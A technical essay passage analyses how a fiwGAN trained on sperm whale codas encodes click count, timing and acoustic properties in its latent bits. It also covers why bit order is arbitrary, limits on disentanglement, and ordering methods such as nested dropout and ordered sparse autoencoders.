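A high number of clicks also doesn't require bit 1 to be 1. The preprint's timing measurements, broken down by number of clicks, show that the generator still produced some ten-click codas when bit 1 was 0 and any one of the other bits varied. Beguš and colleagues point out that no eleven-click codas occurred when they varied bits 0 and 3, but some did occur when they varied bits 2 and 4. The click detector may have miscounted some of these codas because the sounds were noisy. Beguš and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with other detector settings, so the overall difference between bit 1 and the other bits is unlikely to be a detector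 error.

All of these figures describe one bit at a time with the other four at 0, which is one of the 16 combinations those four can take. Bit 1 could have a different effect when bit 3 is on, for example. In the eight-word speech network, the effect of bit 0 on [s]-like noise depended heavily on bit 1.

### Click spacing and regularity

Bit 1 also affects the timing of the clicks. Beguš and colleagues measured the mean interval between clicks and the standard deviation of the intervals within a coda, which is lower when the timing is more regular. Codas with more clicks tend to have shorter intervals, so they analysed each click count from two to eleven separately. In all ten groups, raising bit 1 shortened the intervals and made them more regular. No other bit had an effect in the same direction in every group, although raising bit 3 made the timing more regular in eight of the nine groups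 it produced.

Bit 1's effect on timing regularity, however consistent, is smaller than bit 0's. Among five-click codas, the incremental effect of bit 1 on the standard deviation of the intervals was −0.006, while that of bit 0 was 0.023, nearly four times as large and in the opposite direction. Bit 0 made the timing less regular in eight of its nine groups. Beguš and colleagues mention the remaining effect of bit 3, which they call slight, but don't discuss bit 0's. Judging by effect size, there is at least as much reason to associate timing regularity with bit 0 as with bit 1.

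Splitting the codas by number of clicks also weakens the experiment. The main advantage of the design is that every noise vector receives every setting, and the split loses this. The bit itself changes the number of clicks, so the five-click codas at a high setting come from a different set of noise vectors than the five-click codas at a low setting. Any difference between them may be partly due to the noise vectors.

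The timing results link three properties to bit 1. When it rises, codas have more clicks, and the clicks are closer together and more regular. Bit 1 therefore fails the test for a modular code (one property per bit), unless the three count as aspects of a single property. Beguš and colleagues favour something like this single-property reading. Real codas with many clicks tend to be more regular and more closely spaced, and the network made this connection without receiving any coda with more than five clicks. The researchers see this as a discovery of hidden structure in the data.

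The result is striking because the five coda types in the training set don't contain the pattern in any obvious form. But the measuring procedure could have contributed to it. When several sets of peaks satisfy the detector's thresholds, the detector favors the more evenly spaced set. Sounds become noisier at high settings, which creates more peaks to choose from, so this bias could make the timing look more regular than it is. It wouldn't easily explain why bit 0 has the opposite effect, so it is probably not the full explanation.

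### Bits 0 and 3 and the acoustic properties

The other two assignments concern the sound of the clicks. One property is mean frequency, averaged over the clicks of a coda, and the other is acoustic regularity, which Beguš and colleagues measure as the standard deviation of mean frequency from click to click. The table gives the preprint's average incremental effects, presumably in hertz per unit of $t$, for the whole range and for settings of 1 and above.

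| Bit | Mean frequency, whole range | Mean frequency, t ≥ 1 | Variation between clicks, whole range | Variation between clicks, t ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 128.6 | −21.2 | −10.4 |
| 1 | −30.1 | 11.0 | −22.0 | −10.4 |
| 2 | −44.6 | 4.6 | −35.9 | −30.7 |
| 3 | −45.5 | −8.7 | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| 4 | −54.0 | −15.2 | −34.0 | −21.8 |

Bit 0 is the clear choice for mean frequency. At values above 1, its effect is more than eight times as large as any other bit's. But the effect sets in only at around $t=5$, five times the value that meant "on" during training, so the figures don't establish that bit 0 controlled mean frequency at the values used in training.

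The evidence that bit 3 carries acoustic regularity is weaker. It is the only bit that increases the variation between clicks, but bits 2 and 4 have larger effects in the opposite direction above 1, and over the whole range bit 3 has the smallest effect of the five. Beguš and colleagues choose bit 3 because its effect runs in the opposite direction to the others. They suspect that bits 1, 2 and 4 still have effects because they have not levelled off at 12.5. They may be right, but testing this would require higher settings, where the sounds are noisier. In a later study, they found vowel-like patterns in real codas, which gives some independent support to both acoustic properties.

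The table also allows a rough estimate of the change in mean frequency between −1 and 1. For bit 4, the average over the whole range implies a total fall of about 730 Hz (54.0 × 13.5). Settings above 1 account for about 175 Hz of this (15.2 × 11.5), which leaves about 555 Hz between −1 and 1. The same calculation gives falls of roughly 510 to 650 Hz for the other four bits, including bit 0, which raises the frequency at settings above 1.

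So all five bits have nearly the same effect in this interval. A likely reason is that the output at −1 is close to noise, and raising any bit turns that noise into a coda. If so, much of the entanglement that Beguš and colleagues report inside the training range may come from starting at −1, a value no bit had during training. Measuring how entangled the bits are in normal use would require comparing the 32 codes of zeros and ones directly, as Beguš did with the eight codes of the speech network.

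Bits 2 and 4 have no property assigned to them. If training succeeded, the Q-network can recover these bits too, so they must change something in the sound. The method can't identify what they change, because it only tests properties that an investigator has thought of and can measure automatically. Beguš and colleagues compared the average frequency spectrum of the sounds at different settings and found that it settles near $t=1$ for bits 2 and 4 but keeps changing for bits 0, 1 and 3. The two unassigned bits could have weaker effects, or they could control something that an average spectrum doesn't capture, such as the order of events within a coda.

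### What the regression adds

The averages described so far don't show how much of the variation in the sounds comes from the bit and how much from the noise inputs. To find out, Beguš and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each property from all 100 inputs. The model consists of boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method from game theory that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. For example, if the model predicts six clicks for one sound and five on average, SHAP might credit 0.8 of the extra click to bit 1 and 0.2 to the noise.

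The researchers deliberately let the trees overfit, that is, pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They reasoned that if a bit is really linked to a property, models of very different complexity should all attribute the property to that bit. If there is no link, the more complex models should find spurious patterns and do worse on new examples. For timing regularity, more complex models increasingly picked up spurious patterns when bit 2 varied, but not when bit 1 did.

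For the number of clicks, bit 1 received much more credit than any noise input. At high settings, its contributions had a consistent direction, while those of bit 3 did not. The noise inputs showed no consistent pattern. For click spacing, the noise received a noticeable share of the credit in the model for bit 2, which again suggests that bit 2 has little to do with spacing.

The regression adds information about individual sounds. An average effect of 1.3 clicks could come from a moderate change in most sounds or a large change in a few, and the SHAP results suggest that the effect is fairly regular at high settings. This information is useful because, as Beguš and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint, training doesn't prevent the noise and the code from interacting. The same bit could in principle add clicks with one noise vector and remove them with another.

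The regression adds little evidence that bit 1 has an effect at all. The same 2,500 noise vectors appear at every setting, so the experiment had already ruled out the noise as an explanation for differences in the average number of clicks. The regression also uses the same sounds and click counts, so any errors in them affect it too. Each regression covers sounds in which only one bit varied and the other four were always 0, so it could not estimate the effects of those four or compare bits 1 and 3 in the same set of sounds.

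Beguš and colleagues repeated the click measurements with noise vectors drawn using a different random seed, and the curves matched almost exactly, so 2,500 vectors are enough. They also tested the network at epoch 12,500, and the same bit carried the number of clicks. Both checks used the same training run, so they can't show whether bit 1 would carry the number of clicks again in a new run.

### A second network with six bits

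One piece of evidence on that question comes from another network, which Beguš and colleagues trained from a different random seed with six bits instead of five. They repeated the click experiment on it with −1 as the baseline. Again one bit stood out above the training range, but this time it was bit 0, and bit 4 shared the effect instead of bit 3.

They conclude that the order of the bits "does not imply an ordering of the importance of properties". The result supports this, because the number of clicks moved from the second bit to the first between two networks trained to do the same job, although nothing about the whales had changed. The training objective also ignores bit order.

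The comparison is weak evidence about what stays the same after retraining. It adds only one network, which differs from the first in both random seed and code length, so if the results had differed more, we couldn't have told which change was responsible. In both networks, one bit has the clearest effect on the number of clicks and a second bit has a smaller effect. This gives some support to the view that such networks tend to concentrate this property in one bit, but two networks are too few to show how often they do.

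The comparison also covers only the number of clicks. Neither the paper nor the preprint's appendix reports click spacing, mean frequency or acoustic regularity for the six-bit network, and the notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms describe a replication of the number of clicks alone. This is unfortunate because biologists already classified codas by their clicks, while the acoustic properties were new proposals. We don't know whether a second network gives mean frequency its own bit, or whether any of its bits behaves as bit 3 did for acoustic regularity. Beguš and colleagues have released both trained generators, so other researchers could measure this without the whale recordings.

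### From preprint to publication

Beguš and colleagues posted the first preprint in March 2023 and a revised version in February 2024, then published the study in *Royal Society Open Science* in August 2026. The revised preprint already contains the six-bit network and the conclusion about bit order. The main difference in the published version is that Beguš and colleagues claim less about both whales and individual bits.

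According to the preprint's abstract, the results suggest that sperm whales encode information in the number of clicks, their regularity and the two acoustic properties. The published abstract instead calls these the main properties the model uses to generate believable and informative data. Beguš and colleagues argue in the preprint that the model must treat these properties as critical, and in the published version that it strongly prioritises them. They still write that their results confirm that the number of clicks is seemingly a fundamental property of the communication system. This reasoning is partly circular, because they selected the training data by coda type, and biologists define coda types by the number and timing of clicks.

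In the published version, Beguš and colleagues add two points about individual bits. They attribute the move from bit 1 to bit 0 to permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the latent variables, with matching changes in the network, leaves the outputs unchanged. They also cite proofs that unsupervised learning can't guarantee a disentangled code, and state that they do not claim strict identifiability for single dimensions of the code. They write that a different random start or architecture can permute or rotate the latent variables without changing the distribution of the outputs. The six-bit network is an example of a change in position, but the experiment gives no evidence of a rotation.

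They now interpret the results as evidence that properties such as the number of clicks "reliably concentrate along a low-dimensional direction", not that a particular bit index has a unique meaning. This fits the data better than a claim about bit 1 alone, because a direction in the code can involve two bits, and in both networks a second bit also affected the number of clicks. But two networks are limited evidence for "reliably". Finding such a direction would also require changing several bits together, for example raising bit 1 while lowering bit 3, but every experiment in the study changed one bit at a time.

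## The case that bit identity and order are arbitrary

When Beguš and colleagues trained a second whale network, the number of clicks was encoded in bit 0 instead of bit 1. They say this shows that bit order doesn't rank properties. We can conclude the same thing more confidently from the training procedure alone than from two networks.

A more radical claim is that a property need not correspond to any single bit. This has mathematical support too, but its implications for real networks are much less clear.

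### Why every index is equally likely

The aim is to show that, in a fiwGAN with five bits, for every training run that ends with bit 0 encoding the number of clicks, there is an equally likely run that ends with bit 1 encoding it.

In the original program, *fiwGAN ciwGAN*, the generator's first layer computes

$$h=\beta+\sum_i t_i\,w_i+\text{(noise inputs times their weights)}$$

where $w_i$ is the list of weights for bit $t_i$ and $\beta$ is a list of constants. Each bit's node in the last layer of the Q-network also has its own weights. The index of a bit matters nowhere else in the networks.

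Now compare an original run with a mirror run, which differs from it only by a swap of indices 0 and 1.

1. **Starting weights.** In the mirror run, $w_0$ and $w_1$ trade places, and so do the weights of the Q-network's first two nodes. The program draws the starting weights for every bit independently from the same distribution, so the mirrored start is exactly as likely as the original one.
2. **Codes.** Each update uses a batch of 64 random codes. In the mirror run, the first two entries of every code trade places, so 01101 becomes 10101. Every bit is an independent fair coin flip, which makes the mirrored batch as likely as the original. The noise values and the recordings stay the same.
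3. **Sounds.** The sum $h$ contains the same terms in both runs, so the two generators produce identical sounds. The discriminator, which receives only sounds, gives them identical scores.
4. **Loss.** The Q-network outputs the same probabilities, with the first two in swapped places. $L_I$ adds up the logarithms for all bits with equal weight, so the total is the same.
5. **Update.** The gradient for $w_0$ in the mirror run therefore equals the gradient for $w_1$ in the original run, and vice versa. Beguš used two standard optimisers, Adam and RMSProp. Both adjust each weight according to the history of its own gradients, by the same rule for every weight. After the update, the mirror networks are still the original networks with the two indices swapped.
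6. **Repetition.** Steps 2 to 5 apply to every later update, so the final networks also differ only by the swap.

If the original run encodes the number of clicks mainly in bit 0, the mirror run encodes it mainly in bit 1. Every run with one outcome is paired with an equally likely run with the other, so the two outcomes have the same probability. The same is true for any two indices. If $p$ is the probability that a run encodes the number of clicks mainly in a single bit, then each of the five indices has probability $p/5$ of being that bit.

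The argument leaves $p$ itself open. It could be close to 1 or close to 0.

The symmetry also applies to several properties at once. If five bits each carry a different property, all 5! = 120 assignments of properties to bits are equally likely. If another bit also carries the number of clicks, it is equally likely to be any of the other four.

The bits of a finished network can still differ in importance. In the eight-word speech network, bit 2 contributed most to telling the words apart, but the symmetry means nobody could have predicted that from the bit's index.

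### What the proof assumes

The proof needs every bit to have the same probability of being on, the same distribution of starting weights, and the same place in the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. Changing any of these can break it:

- If bit 0 were on in only 10% of codes, it would suit rare properties better than the other bits would.
- If errors on bit 0 cost more, or if the program introduced the bits one at a time, some bits would have an advantage in acquiring the properties that are easiest to learn.
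- If training continued from an older network, the new network could inherit the old positions.

Designers can also break the symmetry on purpose to give the bits an order. Beguš does not describe doing this for fiwGAN. The whale network ran on a later version of the program, so the proof applies to it only if that version still treated the bits equally.

The investigator's rule for assigning a property to a bit must also ignore the bit's index. Choosing the bit with the largest effect does this, but choosing the first bit whose effect exceeds some threshold would favour low indices even in a perfectly symmetric network.

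"Equally likely" refers to runs with different random seeds. Repeating a run with the same seed, program and hardware should put the property on the same bit, but that would not be evidence that the bits have an order. A smaller complication is that computers round when they add, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the terms, and a real mirror run would gradually drift from the original. The two runs would then no longer match exactly, but it's hard to see how rounding could systematically favour bit 0 over bit 1.

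The symmetry between a bit's two values is slightly weaker than the symmetry between indices. When a bit is 1, the layer adds $w_i$, and when it is 0, the layer adds nothing. To exchange the meanings of 0 and 1, we have to replace $w_i$ with $-w_i$ and add the old $w_i$ to $\beta$. The resulting generator makes the same sounds and gets the same score. But programs usually start $\beta$ at zero, so the exchanged network doesn't correspond to an equally likely start. Training could therefore have some tendency to express a property with "on" rather than "off", although it has no tendency to express it with bit 0 rather than bit 1. (If the bits took the values −1 and 1, reversing the signs of the weights would be enough, and this symmetry would normally be exact too.)

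### How much the second whale network adds

Suppose the number of clicks settles mainly on one bit in both whale networks, and that its index is random. The five-bit network can put it on any index from 0 to 4, and the six-bit network on any index from 0 to 5. The probability that the two agree is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{5}{30}=\frac{1}{6}$$

A symmetric six-bit network has a 1 in 6 chance of using the same index as the five-bit network, whichever index that is. The mismatch that Beguš and colleagues found therefore had a 5 in 6 chance of occurring, even if the five-bit network is not symmetric.

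The mismatch refutes the hypothesis that training always puts the number of clicks on the same index. It is also evidence against a fixed ranking, in which bit 0 always gets the most important property, bit 1 the second most important, and so on. The comparison can't rule out such a ranking, because nobody measured the importance of all the properties in both networks. The number of clicks could have been the second most important property in one network and the most important in the other, though this seems far-fetched, since both networks learned to imitate whale codas.

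Weaker kinds of ordering are even harder to rule out. Suppose some unknown asymmetry made the six-bit network use the same index as the five-bit network half of the time. A mismatch would then have probability 1/2, compared with 5/6 if the index is random, so one mismatch favours the random index by a factor of only 1.7.

A match would also have been weak evidence, because it happens by chance one time in six. If the study had stopped there, readers might easily have concluded that bit 1 was special. Testing the point by experiment would take several networks. Three symmetric five-bit networks would all put the property on the same index with probability 1/25, or 4%, so such agreement would be a reason to look for an asymmetry in the program.

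The case therefore rests mostly on the symmetry argument. In the preprint, Beguš and colleagues attribute the lack of order to "the nature of the unsupervised learning", which the six steps above explain in detail. The lack of labels alone isn't quite enough to make the order arbitrary, because an unsupervised network could have a meaningful order if its program treated the bits differently.

### Codes that mix the bits

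Reordering the bits is harmless because a property that had its own bit still has one afterwards. Other changes to the code do damage, and they can also leave the training score unchanged.

Suppose the Q-network recovers every bit with certainty. Five fair, independent bits give 32 equally likely codes. For any one-to-one relabelling $f$ of these codes, we can build a new generator that responds to the code $t$ exactly as the old one responded to $f(t)$. Since all codes are equally likely, the new generator produces each sound as often as the old one did, and the discriminator's average score doesn't change. A new Q-network can recover $f(t)$ from the sound and look up the matching $t$, so $L_I$, the other part of the objective, stays at its maximum of 5 bits.

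The scrambled arrangement described earlier, in which an [s] appears only when two bits differ, is one such relabelling. The table applies it to clicks and pitch by keeping bit $a$, which sets the number of clicks, and replacing bit $b$, which sets the pitch, with $a$ XOR $b$ ("exclusive or"). XOR is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

| Sound | Old code (a, b) | New code (a, a XOR b) |
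|---|---|---|
| Few clicks, low pitch | 00 | 00 |
| Few clicks, high pitch | 01 | 01 |
| Many clicks, low pitch | 10 | 11 |
| Many clicks, high pitch | 11 | 10 |

The new bits are still fair and independent. The second changes only the pitch, but the first now changes both properties.

This kind of mixing can mislead an experimenter. In the new code, turning on the first bit raises the pitch when the second bit is off and lowers it when the second bit is on. Its average effect on pitch is therefore zero, even though flipping it always changes the pitch. If the experimenter keeps the other bit at 0, as Beguš and colleagues did, turning on either bit appears to raise the pitch. The experimenter might conclude that the two bits share the property and miss that they cancel each other out when both are on.

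The number of possible re-encodings grows quickly with the number of bits. For five bits, the counts are as follows.

| Change to the code | Number of ways | How many keep one property per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the bits and exchange 0 and 1 in any of them | 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 | All |
| Replace the bits with XOR combinations | 31 × 30 × 28 × 24 × 16 = 9,999,360 | 120 |
| Relabel the 32 codes in any way | 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ | 3,840 |

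The second row counts only invertible combinations, meaning those that let us recover the old bits from the new ones. The first new bit can be the XOR of any non-empty selection of the five old bits, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 choices. The second can be any of the other 30. Each later bit must also differ from every XOR of the bits already chosen, which leaves 28, 24 and 16 choices for the third, fourth and fifth. Only 120 of the resulting combinations, or one in 83,328, simply reorder the old bits.

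If training chose at random among all the codes with a perfect score, a code with one property per bit would practically never occur.

### Why fair bits are the hardest case

Statistics might reveal which bits are original and which are mixtures. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, worked out when this is possible for signals with a finite number of values. Independent component analysis recovers independent signals from mixtures of them, such as single voices from recordings of several people talking at once. For binary signals, the mixtures are XOR combinations.

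Yeredor's theorem concerns independent, non-constant binary sources that pass through an unknown invertible XOR mixture. An observer who knows the exact probability of every combination of mixed bits can identify the mixture, up to the order of the sources, if and only if no source is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The reason is that mixing makes bits more random. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a bit is 0 minus the probability that it is 1. A fair bit has $\theta=0$, and a constant one has $\theta=1$ or $-1$. For two independent bits $u$ and $v$,

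$$\theta_{u\,\mathrm{XOR}\,v}=\theta_u\,\theta_v$$

For example, if two bits $a$ and $b$ are each on 10% of the time, both have $\theta=0.8$. Their XOR has $\theta=0.64$, so it is on 18% of the time. Its entropy (its uncertainty in bits) is 0.68, compared with 0.47 for each original bit. The original pair therefore has a total entropy of 0.94, while the pair ($a$, $a$ XOR $b$) has 1.15. The observer can try every way of unmixing the bits and choose one with the lowest total. Yeredor proves that when no source is fair, only the original sources reach the minimum.

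The method cannot separate fair bits. If $\theta_u=0$, the product is also 0, so the mixture is as random as the fair source. Yeredor proves that $u$ XOR $v$ is independent of $v$ if and only if $u$ is fair. The mixed bits then look like two unmixed, independent bits, and no amount of data can reveal the difference. A single fair source is enough to prevent full identification, and in fiwGAN every bit is fair.

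Using unfair bits would not completely solve the problem, because the theorem covers only XOR mixtures. Suppose each of the five bits is on 10% of the time. Codes with the same number of ones are then equally likely, so we can still exchange them without changing how often each sound occurs. This leaves 5! × 10! × 10! × 5! relabellings, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁷, which is far fewer than 32! but far more than the 120 reorderings.

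### The impossibility theorem for continuous variables

Yeredor compares the fair bit to the Gaussian distribution, which causes similar trouble in ordinary independent component analysis. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) also rely on the Gaussian to prove the best-known theorem against disentanglement without labels, which covers continuous latent variables.

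The theorem starts from two or more independent latent variables $z$ with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ with the following two properties:

- The new variables $f(z)$ have exactly the same joint distribution as $z$.
- Almost everywhere, every new variable depends on every old one. In symbols, $\partial f_i/\partial u_j\neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$.

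The proof builds such a function from four operations:

1. Replace each variable with its percentile, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result, using a rotation or reflection that mixes every variable into every other. Independent standard Gaussians have the same distribution in every direction, so the rotated variables are again independent standard Gaussians.
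4. Undo operations 2 and 1, which restores the original distribution.

Suppose there are two latent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and step 3 rotates by 30 degrees. The point (0.50, 0.50) corresponds to (0, 0) on the Gaussian scale, which the rotation leaves unchanged. The point (0.84, 0.50) corresponds to roughly (0.99, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.86, 0.50). Converting back gives (0.81, 0.69). Changing only the first old variable therefore changed both new ones. Infinitely many rotations would work, so there are infinitely many such functions.

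Suppose a method finds a perfectly disentangled description of some data using only the data. By the theorem, a second set of latent variables could have generated exactly the same data, and the description is completely entangled with respect to that set. The data can't be used to identify the true set. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels is "fundamentally impossible without inductive biases" on both the models and the data. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning method favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

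Beguš and colleagues cite this theorem. It applies to their network's 95 noise inputs, which are continuous and independent, but not strictly to the bits, because a two-valued variable has no density.

This also affects their remark that a different random start can "rotate or permute" the latent variables. If we write the values of five bits as −1 and 1, the 32 codes are the corners of a five-dimensional cube. Only 3,840 rotations and reflections carry corners to corners. They are the combinations of reordering the bits and swapping the two values of individual bits, and they are all harmless. For bits, the counterpart of a damaging rotation is a relabelling such as the XOR code, which is not a rotation.

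### Why equal scores need not mean equal chances

The condition "without inductive biases" matters because every real network has such biases. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that what is impossible for arbitrary generative models may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They also trained thousands of networks to test how well existing methods do this.

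For fiwGAN, the relabelling argument establishes only equal scores. The proof about order also needed the swapped weights to be equally likely at the start of training and the optimiser to treat them alike. XOR codes don't meet this additional requirement.

The generator's first layer adds up the contributions of the bits. In the plain code, one bit can raise the pitch by adding a suitable list of weights. In the XOR code, either bit alone must raise the pitch, but the two together must leave it low. A sum can't do this, because if each bit contributes 1, both together contribute 2. Later layers can correct the sum, but the network has to learn the correction. No swap of weights turns a plain network into an XOR network, so the mirror-run argument doesn't show that the two are equally likely.

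These codes all have the same $L_I$ only if the Q-network recovers the bits perfectly. Errors lower $L_I$ more for a scrambled code, because the Q-network gives each bit a separate probability. Suppose it gets each of two properties wrong in 10% of sounds, independently. $L_I$ is then about 1.06 bits with the plain code. With the XOR code, the second bit's error rate rises to 18%, and $L_I$ falls to 0.85 bits.

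Gradient training is more likely to lead to the plain code than to the XOR code because it improves the Q-network in small steps, and early in training the network can benefit from any property that correlates with a single bit. Pitch alone predicts the second bit in the plain code, whereas in the XOR code pitch and the number of clicks predict it only in combination. Neither Beguš nor the whale study measured how strong this tendency is.

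These arguments make it plausible that trained codes are much tidier than a random choice among 32! relabellings would be. They don't guarantee that the tidy properties are the ones people care about. XOR is reversible, so $b$ is the XOR of $a$ and ($a$ XOR $b$). If someone regarded the number of clicks and "mismatch between clicks and pitch" as the two basic properties, the XOR code would be tidy and the plain code would be mixed. Pitch seems more basic to us because we can hear it directly, and a convolutional network can probably detect it more easily than the mismatch. We would need evidence about whales to know whether they divide up their calls in the same way. This is why Locatello and colleagues require a bias that suits the data as well as a bias in the model.

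It is therefore certain that the bit order is random, but not that properties align with single bits. Anyone can check the order by reading the training program. If 20 five-bit networks with different seeds all put the number of clicks on bit 1, it would make sense to search the program for an asymmetry. Alignment depends on the architecture, the noise and the data, and it may differ between properties. For example, the number of clicks could reliably get its own bit while acoustic regularity does not.

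Because bit order is random, testing alignment between networks requires matching their bits by effect instead of by index. The bits of a five-bit network can be paired with different bits of a six-bit one in 720 ways. If both networks give the same properties their own bits, some pairing will match all of those properties, but no pairing will if one network has mixed them by XOR. With so many pairings to choose from, a partial match can easily arise by chance.

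## The case that order and alignment can be built into training

The order of fiwGAN's bits is arbitrary because the training program treats every bit alike, but a designer can write one that doesn't. Most such work concerns autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses data into a code and a decoder network reconstructs the data from it. Some methods give the entries of the code a fixed order without necessarily aligning them with properties. Others encourage alignment, so that each property gets its own entry, but leave the order arbitrary.

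### A linear autoencoder with two units

In a linear autoencoder, each entry of the code, called a unit, is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the units. Suppose each recording consists of three uncorrelated numbers with mean zero: loudness $x_1$ with variance 9, pitch $x_2$ with variance 4, and amount of [s] $x_3$ with variance 1. The code has two units, and training minimises the average squared reconstruction error.

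The best such a code can do is preserve loudness and pitch and lose the [s], which gives an error of 1. The obvious solution is $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=x_2$, but this one works equally well:

$$z_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The decoder can recover loudness from the sum of the two units and pitch from their difference. More generally, let $W_1$ be the encoder's weights, $W_2$ the decoder's and $G$ any invertible matrix. Replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because $G^{-1}G$ is the identity.

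Ordinary training therefore finds the right plane but can settle on any axes within it, as *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) points out. It misses the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. In a linear network, these are easy to recover after training. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) calculates them from the trained weights.

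### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, put the order into the training itself. For each example, the program draws a random cut point $b$ and sets every unit after $b$ to zero, so the decoder has to manage with the first $b$ units. Training minimises the average error over all cut points:

$$C=\sum_{b=1}^{K}p(b)\,C_b$$

Here $K$ is the number of units, $p(b)$ is the probability of cutting after unit $b$, and $C_b$ is the reconstruction error with the first $b$ units.

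Suppose the program in the example keeps only unit 1 half of the time, and the axes are at an angle $\theta$ to loudness and pitch. The error is 1 at any angle with both units, and $5+5\sin^2\theta$ with unit 1 alone.

| What unit 1 carries | Error with unit 1 alone | Error with both units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness (θ = 0°) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal mixture (θ = 45°) | 7.5 | 1 | 4.25 |
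| Pitch (θ = 90°) | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

The average is lowest when unit 1 carries loudness, the direction that reduces the error most.

Rippel and colleagues prove that the principal components, in order of variance, are the unique best solution with nested dropout if every cut point has a non-zero probability and the decoder's columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The proof covers linear decoders, with encoders that are linear or end in a sigmoid (an S-shaped function). They also prove that imposing the order does not reduce accuracy, since every best solution with nested dropout is also a best solution for the ordinary autoencoder.

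If the program never cuts between two units, they always appear together and remain interchangeable. Without the length condition, a unit can double in size while the decoder halves the weight on it. Even with both conditions, we can reverse the sign of a unit, and two directions with equal variance have no order.

Even when the best solution is unique, training may not reach it. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) found in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* that gradient descent reaches the right plane quickly but then rotates the axes very slowly. This slowdown grows at least with the square of the number of units. The reconstruction error hardly changes during the rotation, so training can look finished while the units are still mixed. The rotation was also slow when they ordered the units by penalising the weights of later units more heavily. An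 update rule that rotates the axes explicitly was much faster, but they developed it for linear networks.

Deep networks have no comparable guarantee. In *PCAE*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the linear proofs don't carry over. They tested a nonlinear autoencoder trained on every prefix of its code. On average, it appeared to need 7.4 units for a set of synthetic images with four varying factors and 6.2 for a set with five. With 64 units, it took about 22 times as long as their own method for each pass through a set of celebrity photographs.

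That method penalises variance more in later units and requires distances between codes to match distances between images. It arrived at exactly four and five units in every run. This result shows how many units the method uses, but not whether each unit carries one factor. For example, if horizontal and vertical position vary equally, any two perpendicular axes satisfy the objective equally well.

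Nested dropout can order bits too. Rippel and colleagues trained a deep autoencoder with a binary code on 79 million small images. The leading bits gave a coarse description, and later ones refined it. They set the thresholds so that every bit was on equally often, so the order came from cutting the code short during training, not from some bits being on more often than others.

### What such an order ranks

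In all of these methods, the important units are the ones that reduce reconstruction error most. This is the third sense of importance introduced earlier, where reconstruction is the task and a bit's importance is the loss when it is removed. In the two-unit example, the code drops the [s], although an [s] can distinguish words.

The ranking also depends on the units of measurement. If we recorded the amount of [s] on a scale with steps a tenth as large, its variance would rise from 1 to 100, and unit 1 would encode it instead. In audio, squared error gives loud sounds more weight than quiet ones, so a constant hum could outrank a faint click that matters to a listener. Nested dropout can make the order reproducible, but someone still has to choose the error measure, and nobody knows which one would reflect what matters to whales.

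### Ordered Sparse Autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have a similar ordering problem on a larger scale, because they learn thousands of features, and the features an ordinary one learns vary between random seeds. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders address part of this problem by reconstructing the input from a few prefixes of the feature list, each a different length. Features between the end of one prefix and the end of the next remain interchangeable. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ordered Sparse Autoencoders, which treat every feature as the end of its own prefix and use all the prefixes instead of sampling a few.

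Their theorem states that any best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency, so no freedom to permute them remains. It assumes that:

- every data point is an exact combination of at most $m$ true features,
- any $2m$ of the features are linearly independent,
- no feature ever has a negative strength.

The final step of the proof assumes the frequency order instead of deriving it from the loss. Suppose each data point contains one of two perpendicular features, A (60% of points, strength 1) or B (40%, strength 2). Keeping only A leaves an average squared error of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6, and keeping only B leaves 0.6 × 1² = 0.6, so the loss is lower with the rarer feature first. The theorem needs a further condition that links frequency to strength.

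Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which all features had the same distribution of strengths, so this problem did not arise. They matched the learned features to the true ones and calculated the rank correlation between their positions, which they call orderedness (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Orderedness was 0.73 for the ordered version, 0.12 for a Matryoshka version with fixed groups, and 0.02 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

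They then trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on the activations of Gemma2-2B, a language model from Google, and compared 36 pairs of seeds. Orderedness nearly reached 0.8. For the fixed-group Matryoshka version, it was close to 0 among the first 128 features, which form a single group, and then rose to about 0.5.

A score of 0.8 still leaves a lot of room for movement. The formula for rank correlation is

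$$\mathrm{Ord}=1-\frac{6\sum_j (j-\mu(j))^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $\mu(j)$ is the position in the second network of the feature that matches feature $j$. For all 4,096 features, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about 750 positions. The order separates early features from late ones, but an index does not identify a particular feature.

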